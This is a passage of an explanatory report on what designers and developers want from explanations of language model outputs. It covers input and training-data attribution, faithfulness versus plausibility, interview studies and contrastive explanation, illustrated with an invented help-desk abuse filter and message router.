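# What practitioners want from explanations of language model behaviour, and how they use attribution methods

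## What is an explanation of a language model's output?

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and then classifies, extracts or generates text. An explanation of its output is an account, for a particular audience, of why the model produced that output from that input. People who build search engines, help desks and writing tools with language models regularly need such explanations, for example when a model mislabels a message or ignores half of its instructions in a reply.

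Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, distinguish two tasks that are often both called "explanation". An interpretability method extracts information about some mechanism in the model. Explaining also involves selecting from that information and putting it in terms the audience understands. If a method produces a number for each word of a message, a support manager who receives only those numbers has not yet received an explanation.

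Specialists use the terms "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed fifteen specialists, ten from industry and five from universities, between December 2023 and September 2024. Seven of them treated the two terms as interchangeable. Ten associated explainability with the reasons for a model's output, and ten associated interpretability with the model's inner workings. It therefore helps to start from the question someone wants answered rather than from either term.

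### Tokens, prompts and two kinds of model

Language models read and write text in tokens, which may be single characters, pieces of words or whole words. OpenAI estimates that the average English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The split depends on spelling, capitals and surrounding text, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space before it can each be encoded differently. An explanation method that scores tokens may therefore score fragments of words, and someone then has to decide whether to show those scores separately or add them up for each word.

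A prompt is the text that a person or a program gives to a generating model. It contains instructions, the material to work on, and perhaps a few worked examples. Liao and Vaughan (2023) explain in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* that a new prompt changes what the model does without changing its parameters, the internal numbers set during training. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by training the model further on specialised data.

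A classifier, a model that labels text, returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels. A generative model predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again, so one sentence of a reply is the result of many predictions. Anthropic describes the first stage of training its Claude models as learning to predict the next word across a large body of text. Developers adapted BERT, a Google model, to classification and other tasks. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) dates the heyday of BERT and its relatives to 2018–2021, before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Large language models (LLMs) like ChatGPT can also label text if the prompt asks for a label.

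For a classifier, the thing to explain is fairly clearly the label. Anyone explaining generated text must make two choices, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes. The first is the target, the output to explain, which could be one token, a whole sequence or the correctness of the final answer. The second is the segments, the units of input that receive scores, which could be tokens, sentences or entire retrieved documents. Two people who choose differently can get different explanations of the same reply that are both correct.

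### One label, five questions

Suppose a software company uses a classifier to hold back abusive messages to its help desk. A customer writes, "Hello, the new update killed my screen reader. Could someone please look into it? Thank you." The company's web form adds the line "Sent via complaints form" at the bottom. The classifier gives the message an abuse score of 0.91 out of 1, and the customer never gets an answer. This example is invented, but the situation is common. The team responsible for the classifier can ask at least five questions about what happened.

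| Question | Kind of explanation | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Which words mattered? | Input attribution | Running the model; for some methods, access to its internal calculations |
| What training data taught the model this? | Training-data attribution | The training data and, for some methods, a record of the training |
| What happens inside the model? | Analysis of internals | The model's parameters and intermediate values |
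| What change would alter the label? | Counterfactual edit | Editing the message and running the model again |
| How does the model behave in general? | Global description | Many messages, chosen to cover the cases of interest |

Input attribution scores each part of the message for its influence on the label. An interface usually shows the scores as coloured text, with "killed" perhaps in dark red and "please" hardly tinted. Early explanation research tried to estimate which tokens or short word sequences most influenced a prediction, according to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026). Some methods change the input and measure the effect, while others calculate the scores from the model's own mathematics. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls input attributions "highlight explanations" and points out that separate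 token scores cannot show that two words matter only in combination. For example, "killed" reports a software fault next to "screen reader" but would mean something else next to a person's name, and a single score for "killed" does not show that difference.

Training-data attribution explains an output by the examples the model learned from, rather than by the message itself. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) describes TracIn, a method that estimates a training example's influence by tracking its effect on the parameters during training. The help desk team might use it to find a few hundred old messages that a careless annotator had mislabelled as abusive, and could then correct the labels. The results depend on the method, though. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single family of methods may give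 an incomplete view of data influence, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

An analysis of internals examines the values and components between a model's input and output. For example, a researcher might train a small second classifier, called a probe, to detect hostility in the model's intermediate values. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it when assigning the label, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Product teams have also found this kind of work less useful than researchers have. Calderon and Reichart sorted some 2,000 papers on interpretability and found that explanations of internal components rarely appeared outside the language-processing field.

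A counterfactual edit is the most direct of the five. The practitioner changes one thing in the message, such as replacing "killed" with "broke", and runs the model again to see whether the label changes. The result is an observed fact about the model's behaviour, but only for that pair of messages, and a person still has to think of the right edit. If the model generates text, a different reply after one edit may not be due to the edit, because, as Liao and Vaughan note, the same prompt can yield different responses on different runs.

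A global description covers the model's behaviour over many inputs. For example, the team could write a hundred polite complaints that use violent verbs, such as "killed" or "murdered", to describe what an update did, and count how many the classifier marks as abusive. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) match global methods to the people who develop and audit a model, and explanations of single outputs to the people who must act on a decision or are affected by it. This is sensible, because a two per cent error rate doesn't explain to the customer with the broken screen reader how the model classified their message, and an explanation of that one message gives a manager little reason to retrain the model.

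One model can support several of these explanations. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B so that any group of tokens it generates can be traced to input tokens, human-readable concepts and training data. They had to redesign the data, the architecture and the training objective, which a team using somebody else's model cannot do. The rest of this report is mainly about input attribution, which requires much less. It covers the other kinds of explanation where they can be used to test input attribution or to answer questions that input attribution cannot.

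### When a highlight looks right and is wrong

Suppose the team runs an attribution tool on the message and it highlights "killed". Everyone in the meeting finds this convincing, because they expect an abuse filter to react to a violent verb. Then a developer replaces "killed" with "broke", and the abuse score goes from 0.91 to 0.90. The developer restores the word and deletes the line "Sent via complaints form", and the score falls to 0.12. In this message, "killed" was neither necessary nor sufficient for the label. The label depended on a line that the customer did not write, perhaps because angry customers had favoured that form when the company collected its training data.

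Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard terms for this problem. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The highlight on "killed" was plausible but unfaithful. A highlight on the form's footer would have been faithful but less plausible, since half the people in the meeting would have thought it was a bug in the tool. In Jacovi and Goldberg's higher-stakes example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

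Nobody can therefore check whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. Anyone who needs the explanation doesn't already know how the model reached its output, so they can only judge whether the explanation seems reasonable. A common research measure, the overlap between a model's highlights and the words that human annotators marked, has the same limitation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) classes that overlap as a measure of plausibility, and highlighting "killed" would have scored well on it.

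A test of an explanation has to involve the model, and the explanation has to be able to fail it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which still uses the 2020 definitions, gives the example of a method that explains nothing about the model because it produces the same explanation after someone randomises the model's parameters. The developer's two edits were a small, imperfect test of this sort. If the verb and the footer had each been enough to trigger the label, removing only one would have changed nothing, and the developer would have had to remove both to see any effect. Deleting text can also produce a message unlike any the model saw in training, and the model's response to such a message is weak evidence of how it handled the original.

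For reasons like these, Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so it is always possible to find an input on which it misleads. A team needs to know whether a method is faithful enough for its model, its task and the kind of text it handles.

A further property is utility, Sun's term for whether an explanation helps a person reach a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system to show why utility is not evidence of faithfulness. Their imaginary tool highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever the model is wrong. People who use the tool would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would look silly and alert them to errors, but every highlight would be a false account of what the model did.

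### Designers, developers and end users

In this report, a practitioner is someone who designs, builds or maintains a product that uses a language model. Dhaini and colleagues' ten industry interviewees were nearly all data scientists and machine-learning engineers. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed nineteen people from a wider range of jobs between February and May 2025: six research professionals, four designers, four software engineers, three data scientists and two marketing professionals. Most of these nineteen did not train models but used another company's model through an API, a connection over which one program sends requests to another. Liao and Vaughan predicted in 2023 that ready-made models would open this work to "developers, entrepreneurs, product managers, designers, or essentially anyone".

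Of the people who build a product, designers tend to have the least direct access to the model. For *Designerly Understanding* (2023), Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues interviewed 23 user-experience design practitioners, 17 of them from one large technology company. Twelve described work with third-party models. Many could not try a model themselves and relied on documentation, sample outputs and conversations with data scientists. Two had put together their own test inputs and asked engineers to run them. The interviews predate the spread of chat assistants at work. A designer can now try a chatbot in a minute, but that doesn't show how the classifier in their company's own help desk behaves. Designers can, however, change the product around the model. The help desk's designer could send doubtful messages to a person instead of blocking them, or tell customers when the filter has held a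 message back.

The developer can usually run the model at will, which is enough to make counterfactual edits. A developer can also rewrite a prompt, change which documents the system retrieves, raise the score at which the filter acts or strip the form's footer from the classifier's input. A team that runs an open model on its own machines can inspect the parameters, while a customer of an API generally gets outputs and little else. Having so many parts to change also makes it harder to find the cause of a failure. The practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed often knew that the product had failed but could not tell whether the prompt, the retrieval or the model was responsible.

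End users work with the finished product and are non-experts only in the sense that they rarely have training in machine learning. Dhar and colleagues distinguish operators from subjects. Operators, such as doctors and bankers, know their own field well and use a model's output to make decisions, while subjects are the people those decisions affect. A support agent who reads the held messages is an operator. The agent knows far more than the developer about how abusive customers write, and can release a message but cannot repair the filter. The roles overlap in practice, since a designer may have no more technical training than the agent, and a developer may spend a week auditing the model for someone else.

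The customer is a subject and has the fewest options. They can't access the classifier or see the footer, and can change only the wording of their message. If the company gave them the highlight as its explanation, they would rewrite the sentence about the screen reader and send the message through the same form, and the same filter would catch it again.

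## What do designers and developers want explanations to tell them?

Designers and developers usually ask for an explanation because they have a decision to make, such as which articles to summarise, which training examples to relabel or what to tell a nervous client. What they want to know about the model depends on that decision. The most detailed evidence about designers comes from an exercise in which they had to invent a product feature, while the evidence about developers comes mainly from interviews about past projects.

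### Designing around a text summariser

Liao and colleagues asked each of 23 design practitioners to think aloud while working on a problem during an hour-long online interview. In the scenario, users of a microblogging site modelled on Twitter spread misinformation by sharing articles they didn't understand. The company had already paid for a text summariser, and participants had up to 25 minutes to come up with a feature that used it.

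The summariser, based on a Microsoft service, was extractive, meaning it copied sentences from an article instead of writing new ones. By default it returned three sentences, each with its position in the article and a score between 0 and 1 for its relevance to the main idea. Participants received documentation on the model's intended uses and limitations, and a spreadsheet of 20 articles of various genres and lengths with their summaries. Once they had a first idea, the interviewer gave them a checklist of things to design for and a list of possible harms, such as a bias towards sentences near the start of an article, and asked them to revise it.

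Seventeen of the 23 proposed showing a summary next to the shared article. Working out the details raised questions that the documentation did not answer.

| Information requested | Participants | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| How or why the model picks sentences | 13 | Predicting what summaries will contain and which articles will cause trouble |
| Training data | 12 | Judging whether the site's articles resemble those the model learned from |
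| Performance on different kinds of article | 6 | Deciding where to leave the feature out |
| Confidence scores | 6 | Blocking poor summaries |
| Scope for customising or improving the model | 5 | Planning with engineers |
| Typical patterns in the output, such as length | 4 | Predicting how summaries will read |
| Algorithm and development history | 4 | Spotting biases and talking to data scientists |

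Some participants asked for "explainability" by name, but most asked how the model summarised or why it had extracted a particular sentence. Liao and colleagues traced these requests to four goals.

The first goal was to generate ideas and eliminate the risky ones. Fourteen participants thought of several features and narrowed them down. One designer had three candidates, including an "intervention" that made users take an extra step to read a summary. The designer studied the sample summaries to judge how often users might take that step only to read nonsense. Another participant asked, "does it give more importance to numbers?", reasoning that if it did, numbers might appear more often in the summaries. The answer would have helped to predict what readers would see, but no particular design choice depended on it.

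An interaction designer asked whether the summariser was "only pulling out objective facts? Or also peoples' quotes?" She reasoned that if it looked for definitive statements, it would not work for opinion pieces. Nobody could answer her question, so she relied on the sample outputs and excluded opinion pieces from her feature. She said afterwards that she did not understand the model well and had made an assumption.

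Her choice is an example of the second goal, conditional design, which is Liao and colleagues' term for treating different kinds of input or output differently. Nine participants did this. One applied the summariser only to longer articles, and another ignored a poor summary of a travel article because misinformation about travel seemed less serious. Users may find a product with such conditions inconsistent, and the team may need a second model to detect an article's genre. Designers therefore wanted to know whether a weakness was common and harmful enough to justify a special case.

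Participants had no attribution tool. With one, they could have attributed the relevance score of an extracted sentence (the target) to the words of the article (the segments). This might have shown that a percentage raised one sentence's score. But both designers were asking about a tendency across articles, so somebody would have had to repeat the analysis on many of them. They could also have replaced the figures in a few dozen articles with words like "many" and checked whether the summariser still chose the same sentences.

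The third goal was transparency for the people who would use the feature. Ten participants put information from the documentation into their designs, and some also wanted to show users how the summariser worked. They struggled to turn technical notes into text that people would read while scrolling. A product manager imagined a pop-up that mentioned "certain limitations" and linked to the documentation, which would have left users to make sense of the technical notes themselves. Some participants said that in their own jobs they ask data scientists the questions users are likely to have, which they couldn't do with a document.

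The fourth goal was to negotiate with colleagues. Participants saw it as their job to object when a model might harm users, and several argued against using the summariser after reading the list of harms. Others asked whether engineers could fine-tune it on the site's own articles, or whether the supplier planned to remove a limitation they were about to design around. A general account of the algorithm is of limited use in such an argument. A designer at the help desk would do better to show the team how much deleting the form's footer lowers the abuse score.

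### Experience and the feeling of understanding

Six of the 23 participants had little or no experience of designing AI features. Five of these six skipped examining several sample outputs, compared with two of the other 17. Yet three of the six said they understood the model well, compared with two of the other 17.

Among the less experienced designers, three built their visuals around a single summary, while others quickly produced many ideas without checking whether the model could support them. One of these ideas was to use a summary to identify links with disputable content, but the model only copies out sentences and cannot tell which claims are disputed. The more experienced designers looked for articles that might make the model fail, and were more likely to find the information they were given inadequate.

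These groups are very small. One different answer among the six would have changed 50% to 33% or 67%, and Liao and colleagues say that they do not intend the comparison to generalise. They also did not separately test how well anyone understood the model. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a person who has seen one good summary has had little chance to see a bad one. A single convincing highlight could create the same false confidence, although this exercise did not test that.

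The participants had little difficulty reading the documentation but had trouble applying it. For example, after reading that the summariser might do worse on text that was less like well-formed sentences, designers had to work out which users shared such articles and how a bad summary would affect them. Liao and colleagues conclude that designers need to be able to test a model with their own examples and hypotheses, because documentation writers can't anticipate every product.

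They chose a narrow summariser because a general model such as GPT-3 would have made the exercise too open-ended. With a general model, the designer who worried about opinion pieces would have had to consider the prompt as well as the article as a possible cause of an odd summary.

### Nine kinds of question

An earlier study, *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), offers nine categories for sorting these questions. The researchers listed the explanation methods then available and the questions each could answer, then added questions about training data, output and performance. They showed the questions on cards to 20 UX and design practitioners at IBM and asked whether users of their products raised them. Most of the products supported analysis or decisions, for example in medicine and supply chains, and not all worked with text.

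The table applies the nine categories to the help desk from the previous section, whose filter held back a polite complaint. It also shows what input attribution can contribute.

| Question type | At the help desk | Can input attribution answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did the filter hold this message? | Yes, as far as the message itself is concerned |
| Why not | Why didn't the filter treat it as an ordinary complaint? | Only if the method compares the two outcomes |
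| How | How does the filter decide in general? | Partly, if someone combines scores from many messages |
| What if | What if the customer had written "broke"? | No, but the scores can suggest which edit to try |
| How to be that | What is the smallest change that would get the message through? | No; this takes a search through possible edits |
| How to still be this | How much could the message change and still be held? | No; this also takes repeated edits |
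| Input | What messages did the filter learn from? | No; this takes a description of the training data |
| Output | What should a support agent do with a score of 0.91? | No; this takes guidance on using the product |
| Performance | How often does the filter hold polite complaints? | No; this takes a set of correctly labelled messages |

The practitioners mentioned 170 questions from users, and 124 of them fitted the nine categories. Of the remaining 46, the researchers set 22 aside as too specific to one product. The other 24 were about new topics, such as how the system would change over time and what its terms meant.

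"Why" questions came up for every product, often after a surprising result, and practitioners frequently ranked them among the most important. But the researchers had put "why" and "why not" on the same card to save time, so the high ranking covers both. Their own table lists scores for the features of one input as a way to answer only "why". Practitioners noticed the difference. Some who worked on text products complained that highlighted keywords could not explain an error. One who worked on a sales tool had tried LIME, a perturbation method (one that changes the input and measures how the output changes). LIME attributed a poor sales forecast for a garment to its boot cut, and the practitioner asked, "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?"

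Practitioners repeatedly ranked information about a model's performance near the bottom, which surprised the researchers. Some doubted that a lay user could do anything with an accuracy figure. In supply chains, by contrast, the reason for a prediction could determine what a manager did next. If the system predicted a late delivery because of the weather, the manager could do nothing about it, but a smaller problem might need only a phone call. The manager wants to know about the delivery, and the model's reasoning is useful only for what it shows about that.

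This evidence is second-hand, because Liao and colleagues asked designers at one company what users wanted instead of asking the users. They also based their categories on existing methods, so a need that no method met in 2020 could be included only if a practitioner mentioned it.

### Justifying outputs and repairing models

When Dhaini and colleagues asked their fifteen specialists why they used explanation methods, most gave reasons that involved other people. The researchers sorted the answers into four goals from an existing scheme: justifying outputs, controlling the model, improving it and discovering something. Thirteen of the specialists cited justification, which could mean winning users' trust or complying with regulations. Five cited control and one cited improvement. One data scientist at a consultancy wanted to reassure clients whose fear of a model with unexplained outputs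 was delaying its introduction.

At least seven of the fifteen interviewees wanted explanations partly to fix something, which is more than these counts suggest. Four gave debugging, the search for the cause of a fault, as a goal. The researchers also describe three others who used explanations to debug models for translation or legal work, although the researchers' summary lists all three under justification alone.

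Seven interviewees worked on projects where explainability was a main requirement, and five on projects where it was an additional feature. Three said it had not been considered in theirs. The projects that required it included work in finance and medicine and a system that matched CVs to jobs. The study included only people with experience in explainability or interpretability, so such requirements are probably less common among developers at large. The figures also include five or six university researchers (the paper gives both numbers).

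The specialists mentioned faithfulness, simplicity and help with debugging when asked what makes an explanation useful. One university researcher wanted an explanation that "actually reflects what the model does". A data scientist wanted to see the most important features behind a decision, which input attribution offers. Another researcher hoped for explanations that pointed to the training examples behind wrong decisions, which input attribution cannot do because it scores only the input.

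Simplicity and faithfulness can conflict because they serve different goals. At the help desk, the highlight on "killed" would have reassured a client but led the developer to look for the wrong fault. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that lay people tend to prioritise simplicity, while developers tend to prioritise faithfulness. Their interviewees also found that explanations clear to them could be unclear to clients and project partners.

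Practitioners already had to explain models to others before the current generation of LLMs. For *Who needs to know what, when?* (2021), Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues interviewed 30 people at a large technology company in August and September 2019. The interviewees were mostly researchers, data scientists, strategists and product managers, and all had worked on AI projects involving text and had explained such a system to somebody else. They reported a need for explanations of, among other things, the model's inner workings, its data and overall design, the ethical considerations built into it, mismatches with what people expected, and what a business could do with the results. Input attribution can help explain a mismatch over a particular output, but it reveals little about the data or the ethics. The interviewees also worried about revealing too much. Because the researchers recruited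 only people who had given explanations, the study is better evidence of the variety of these needs than of how common each one is.

### Predicting new cases and fixing old ones

Designers and developers may want different things from an explanation of the same odd output. In the summariser exercise, designers asked for an explanation of a summary they had seen, then used it to try to infer whether the model would treat other articles the same way. They were designing for users and articles that did not exist yet. The developers Dhaini and colleagues interviewed more often started with a prediction that was wrong or that someone distrusted, and wanted to find a cause they could remove or a reason they could give for the prediction.

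Suppose the designer and the developer both learn that the footer on the help desk's web form caused the filter to hold the complaint. The developer can strip the footer from the classifier's input, rerun the message and confirm the repair. The designer still wants to know whether other forms add similar footers, whether some groups of customers use those forms more, and what should happen to a polite message that the filter holds next month for a different reason. An explanation that is sufficient for the repair may be too narrow to answer these questions.

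Part of the contrast may come from the stage of work rather than the job. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the need for explanation changed over the course of a project. Liao and colleagues asked designers to imagine a new product, whereas Dhaini and colleagues asked specialists about projects they had worked on. A developer choosing between two models also has to predict how they will behave on new inputs, and a designer responsible for a live product has to deal with past failures. Designers also have to justify the product to users, as developers do to clients and managers.

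### Explanations from the training data

Twelve of the 23 designers in the summariser exercise asked about the training data, mainly for a general description of it. Developers have a more specific use for the data because they can often change it. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with six model developers and four end users, held between June and September 2023. The interviewees worked in fields that included health care, human resources and autonomous vehicles, and none of them knew of training-data attribution.

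The developers liked the idea when they heard it. Several used standard model designs and spent most of their effort on data, where they found wrong labels, missing entries and outdated records. One expected to save time if a tool could identify faulty examples. Another doubted that a single example from a large dataset would be very informative, and wanted to see relevant data at "collection level".

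The end users had less use for information about training data. The chatbot users had not known what data their systems learned from. A doctor was curious about training data but called it a luxury that required time. The same doctor had used heatmaps, which highlight parts of an X-ray as input attribution highlights words, and objected that after seeing one, "I still don't know why this is atelectasis but not pleural effusion". A highlight over the lower lung could indicate either atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) or pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). IBM's practitioners had made much the same complaint about highlighted keywords.

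The research group then tested developers' preferences in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024). Between June and August 2024, they surveyed 31 people with experience of developing models. Each participant tried a mock debugging tool on a misclassified bird photograph and a wrong credit decision. Participants could choose whether the tool ranked training examples by the effect of removing them, changing their labels or giving them more weight, and could choose to see between one and ten examples.

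Much of the research on training-data attribution concerns one example at a time. Its standard score is a subtraction:

influence of an example = error on the test case after retraining without the example − error with the example included

A negative score means that the model does better on the test case without the example, so the example is suspect. Most methods estimate the score because retraining the model without each example would take far too much computation.

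The survey gave little support to that focus. Of 61 choices, none was for a single example and 39 were for ten, the maximum offered, so some participants might have wanted more. Participants said that a group of examples gave them a better overview of the error and let them check their own theory of its cause. Preferences about ranking were divided, with 24 choices for extra weight, 23 for removal and 14 for changed labels. Developers who suspected that the dataset lacked variety often wanted to add data, so a list of examples to delete would not have helped them.

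The survey used photographs and tables, so it does not show how many examples a developer would want to read if each were a long document. The tool was also unfamiliar to participants, some of whom tried every setting and submitted the one that improved performance most. Training-data attribution is also less practical for teams that use another company's model, because they usually cannot inspect or change the training data, though they can still edit the input. A team with access to both can combine input and training-data attribution, as one interviewed developer suggested. At the help desk, input attribution could show that the footer raised the score, and training-data attribution could find the old abusive messages that taught the classifier to associate the footer with abuse.

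### News engineers who manage without explanation methods

Most of these studies either recruited people who already worked with explanations or prompted participants to discuss them. Interviews with people who build news recommendation systems give some idea of whether demand for explanations is more widespread. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC, the *Los Angeles Times* and *Der Spiegel*. The interviewer asked about their work and its difficulties before raising explainability. The comparison is indirect because recommendation systems choose articles and need not contain a language model.

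None of the nine organisations said it used explainability algorithms. One interviewee thought their engineers "probably use everything", including feature attribution, but could not say what they did. Other work took priority. Interviewees had trouble with data and old infrastructure, and some worked in small teams. Few saw much reader demand for explanations. One recalled a single enquiry, from a student, in the recommender's first year.

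The engineers did want to understand their systems, and mostly did so by hand, either checking the recommendations for a few users or comparing a reader's history with those of similar readers. Three organisations had dashboards where editors could follow what the recommender did. One interviewee was not satisfied with such checks and said it would be great to know of a method that caught everything that could go wrong. Kareem and colleagues recommend starting with tools for editors and more systematic debugging before building elaborate explanations for readers.

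In one case, a recommender linked a report of arson attacks at a synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day, and editors warned that the pairing might be inappropriate. The engineer could see what the two articles had in common. An attribution would probably have highlighted the same connection, but an editor would still have had to judge whether to publish the link.

The contrast with the specialists in finance and medicine may reflect the stakes, since a poor reading suggestion usually does less harm than a wrong medical or credit decision. It may also reflect recruitment, because Dhaini and colleagues looked for people who worked on explainability. One of the news organisations avoided much of the problem by not personalising its recommendations, and its engineer said that explainability was therefore not a hard requirement.

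## Why does unexpected behaviour prompt requests for explanation?

Liao and colleagues report that "distinct or unexpected" behaviour in sample summaries often led designers in the summariser exercise to ask what the model relied on or what its outputs were generally like. They give no count, and they were describing designers who were weighing up early ideas, so this may not hold for every request in the exercise. The three specialists who told Dhaini and colleagues about debugging models for translation or legal work also wanted explanations of unexpected decisions.

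Neither study tested whether surprise causes requests for explanation. Psychologists have studied this directly, though mostly with everyday events rather than language models.

### How people decide what needs explaining

In five experiments published in 1981, Wong and Weiner asked people what questions came to mind after various outcomes. People were most likely to look for a cause when the outcome was both unexpected and bad. If designers behave the same way, they will question a garbled summary more readily than a surprisingly good one, even though both show that they misjudged the model.

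*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. It includes the psychologist Fritz Heider's idea that people seek explanations to build a stable picture of the world that lets them predict and control it. An unexpected event suggests that their picture is missing something. People then think of hypotheses that would make the event unsurprising, judge how plausible each one is, and settle on the best, a process philosophers call abductive reasoning.

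Most events have too many causes to list, so people also have to choose which ones to mention. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, illustrates the choice with a train crash. The train would not have crashed if it had been slower or lighter, or if a rail had not been bent. If trains normally run safely at that speed and weight, people name the bent rail as the cause and treat speed and weight as background.

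Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, called this the abnormal conditions focus model and tested it in two experiments. Participants read short descriptions of different events with the same pattern of facts. In one, Ralph trips over Linda while dancing. He has almost always tripped over her in the past, he trips over almost all his other partners, and almost everyone else trips over Linda. Participants concluded that something was special about both Ralph and Linda. In another, Sally buys something at a supermarket, as she almost always does there and elsewhere, and as almost everyone else does. Participants said that nothing was special about Sally, the supermarket or the occasion. Their conclusions differed because of what they already knew about dancing and shopping.

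This way of choosing causes saves effort, but it can mislead someone investigating a model. In the help desk's abuse filter, "killed" was an unusual word for a polite message, while "Sent via complaints form" appeared on every message from that form. The team would naturally treat the familiar line as background, although the filter depended on it. People also favour causes they can see. Miller cites research suggesting that people asked why spiders scare them will mention the legs more readily than their parents' fear of spiders, although such fears tend to run in families. Likewise, a practitioner reading a message may suspect a word in it long before wondering how the company collected the training data.

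### Naming the output you expected

Many of the philosophers and psychologists in Miller's review argue that every "why" question contains an unspoken "rather than". They call the event that happened the fact, and the alternative the person had in mind the foil. A contrastive explanation says why the fact occurred rather than the foil. According to the philosopher Peter Lipton, it must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot was a reason to do either.

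The same thing happens with classifiers. Suppose the help desk has a second classifier, a router that sends each message to technical support, billing or sales. A customer writes, "I pay through the app. This month you charged me twice and the screen froze. Please refund the second payment." The router sends the message to technical support. A developer expected billing because the customer wants a refund. The developer suspects that two parts of the message led to this result, so they remove each in turn and rerun the router. The scores below are invented, and the highest score in each row decides where the message goes.

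| Message | Technical support | Billing | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Without "I pay through the app" | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Without "and the screen froze" | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The sentence about the app is the better answer to the question "Why technical support?", because removing it lowers the technical support score by 2.5, while removing the sentence about the frozen screen lowers it by 1.5. But the app sentence supports billing almost as strongly, perhaps because existing customers mention the app and people enquiring about a purchase do not. Removing it therefore reduces technical support's lead over billing only from 1.0 to 0.9.

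The mention of the frozen screen explains why the message went to technical support rather than billing. Removing that phrase leaves the billing score unchanged but sends the message to billing. For a developer who had expected sales, the explanation would again be the sentence about the app, which does most to separate technical support from sales. Contrastive attribution methods make this comparison by scoring each part of the input for its effect on the difference between two outputs.

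The foil can be another label, but Miller describes a scheme by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber that also includes contrasts between two objects and between two times. The developer might ask why this refund request went to technical support when another customer's went to billing, and answering that requires comparing the two messages. They might also ask why the router sends the message to technical support today when it sent the identical text to billing last week. In that case, something in the system must have changed, such as the model version, and scores for the words of today's message won't show what changed.

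People often leave the foil out, so whoever answers has to guess it. Reading "Why technical support?" as "Why technical support rather than anything else?" doesn't help much, because a full answer would have to list every cause. Van Bouwel and Weber also doubt that every "why" question has a foil. They think people ask some out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens.

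### Repair, prediction and a better picture of the model

Once the developer knows about the frozen screen, they can use the answer to repair the router, predict what it will do with other messages, or correct their own idea of how it works. These uses need different amounts of evidence.

Forwarding the message to billing requires no explanation. A more lasting fix might be a rule that sends every refund request to billing, whatever else the customer mentions. The developer can test the rule on the original message, but needs other messages to find out whether it causes new mistakes.

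Predicting how the phrase will affect other messages takes more work. The developer could add "and the screen froze" to twenty other refund requests and count how many move from billing to technical support. If eighteen move, the phrase probably has a general effect, but if only two do, something else in the original message must have contributed.

Hilton makes a similar distinction between explaining one event and identifying a general tendency. Suppose Paul helps Linda today, though he has hardly ever helped her before. He helps almost everyone else, and almost everyone else helps her. People mostly attribute today's help to something about the occasion, but they would probably still call Paul a helpful person. They explain the event by comparing it with cases where it didn't happen, and they identify the tendency by looking for what many cases have in common. A surprising output is one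 event, so it can't establish a tendency.

An explanation can also change which cases people think are similar. Miller describes experiments in which Bob Rehder asked participants whether a property of one thing would also hold for another. When participants had to find their own explanation, they relied on how many features the two things shared. When Rehder gave them an explanation, they generalised almost only to things with the features it mentioned. A designer who hears that the frozen screen misdirected a refund request may therefore watch for messages about frozen screens and overlook other refund requests. If the explanation is unfaithful, the designer will watch the wrong messages.

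Working out an explanation for oneself also has a drawback. In another experiment that Miller reports, participants learned to sort examples into categories, and some had to explain the categories as they went. Those who explained did better on items that fitted the general pattern and worse on exceptions. A developer with a neat theory about frozen screens could likewise misjudge the cases that don't fit it.

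The developer may also be surprised because they were wrong about the router. They had assumed that it depended only on what the customer asked for, and the test suggests that it also depends on the symptoms the customer describes. They may even have been wrong about what the router is supposed to do. If the company wants technical support to handle double charges that follow a crash, the router was right. Saying "I expected billing" helps because, as Miller points out, a person who names a foil (here, the outcome they expected) also indicates which part of the model they don't understand. A colleague who knows the routing policy could then clear up the confusion without an attribution tool.

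### Do contrastive answers satisfy people?

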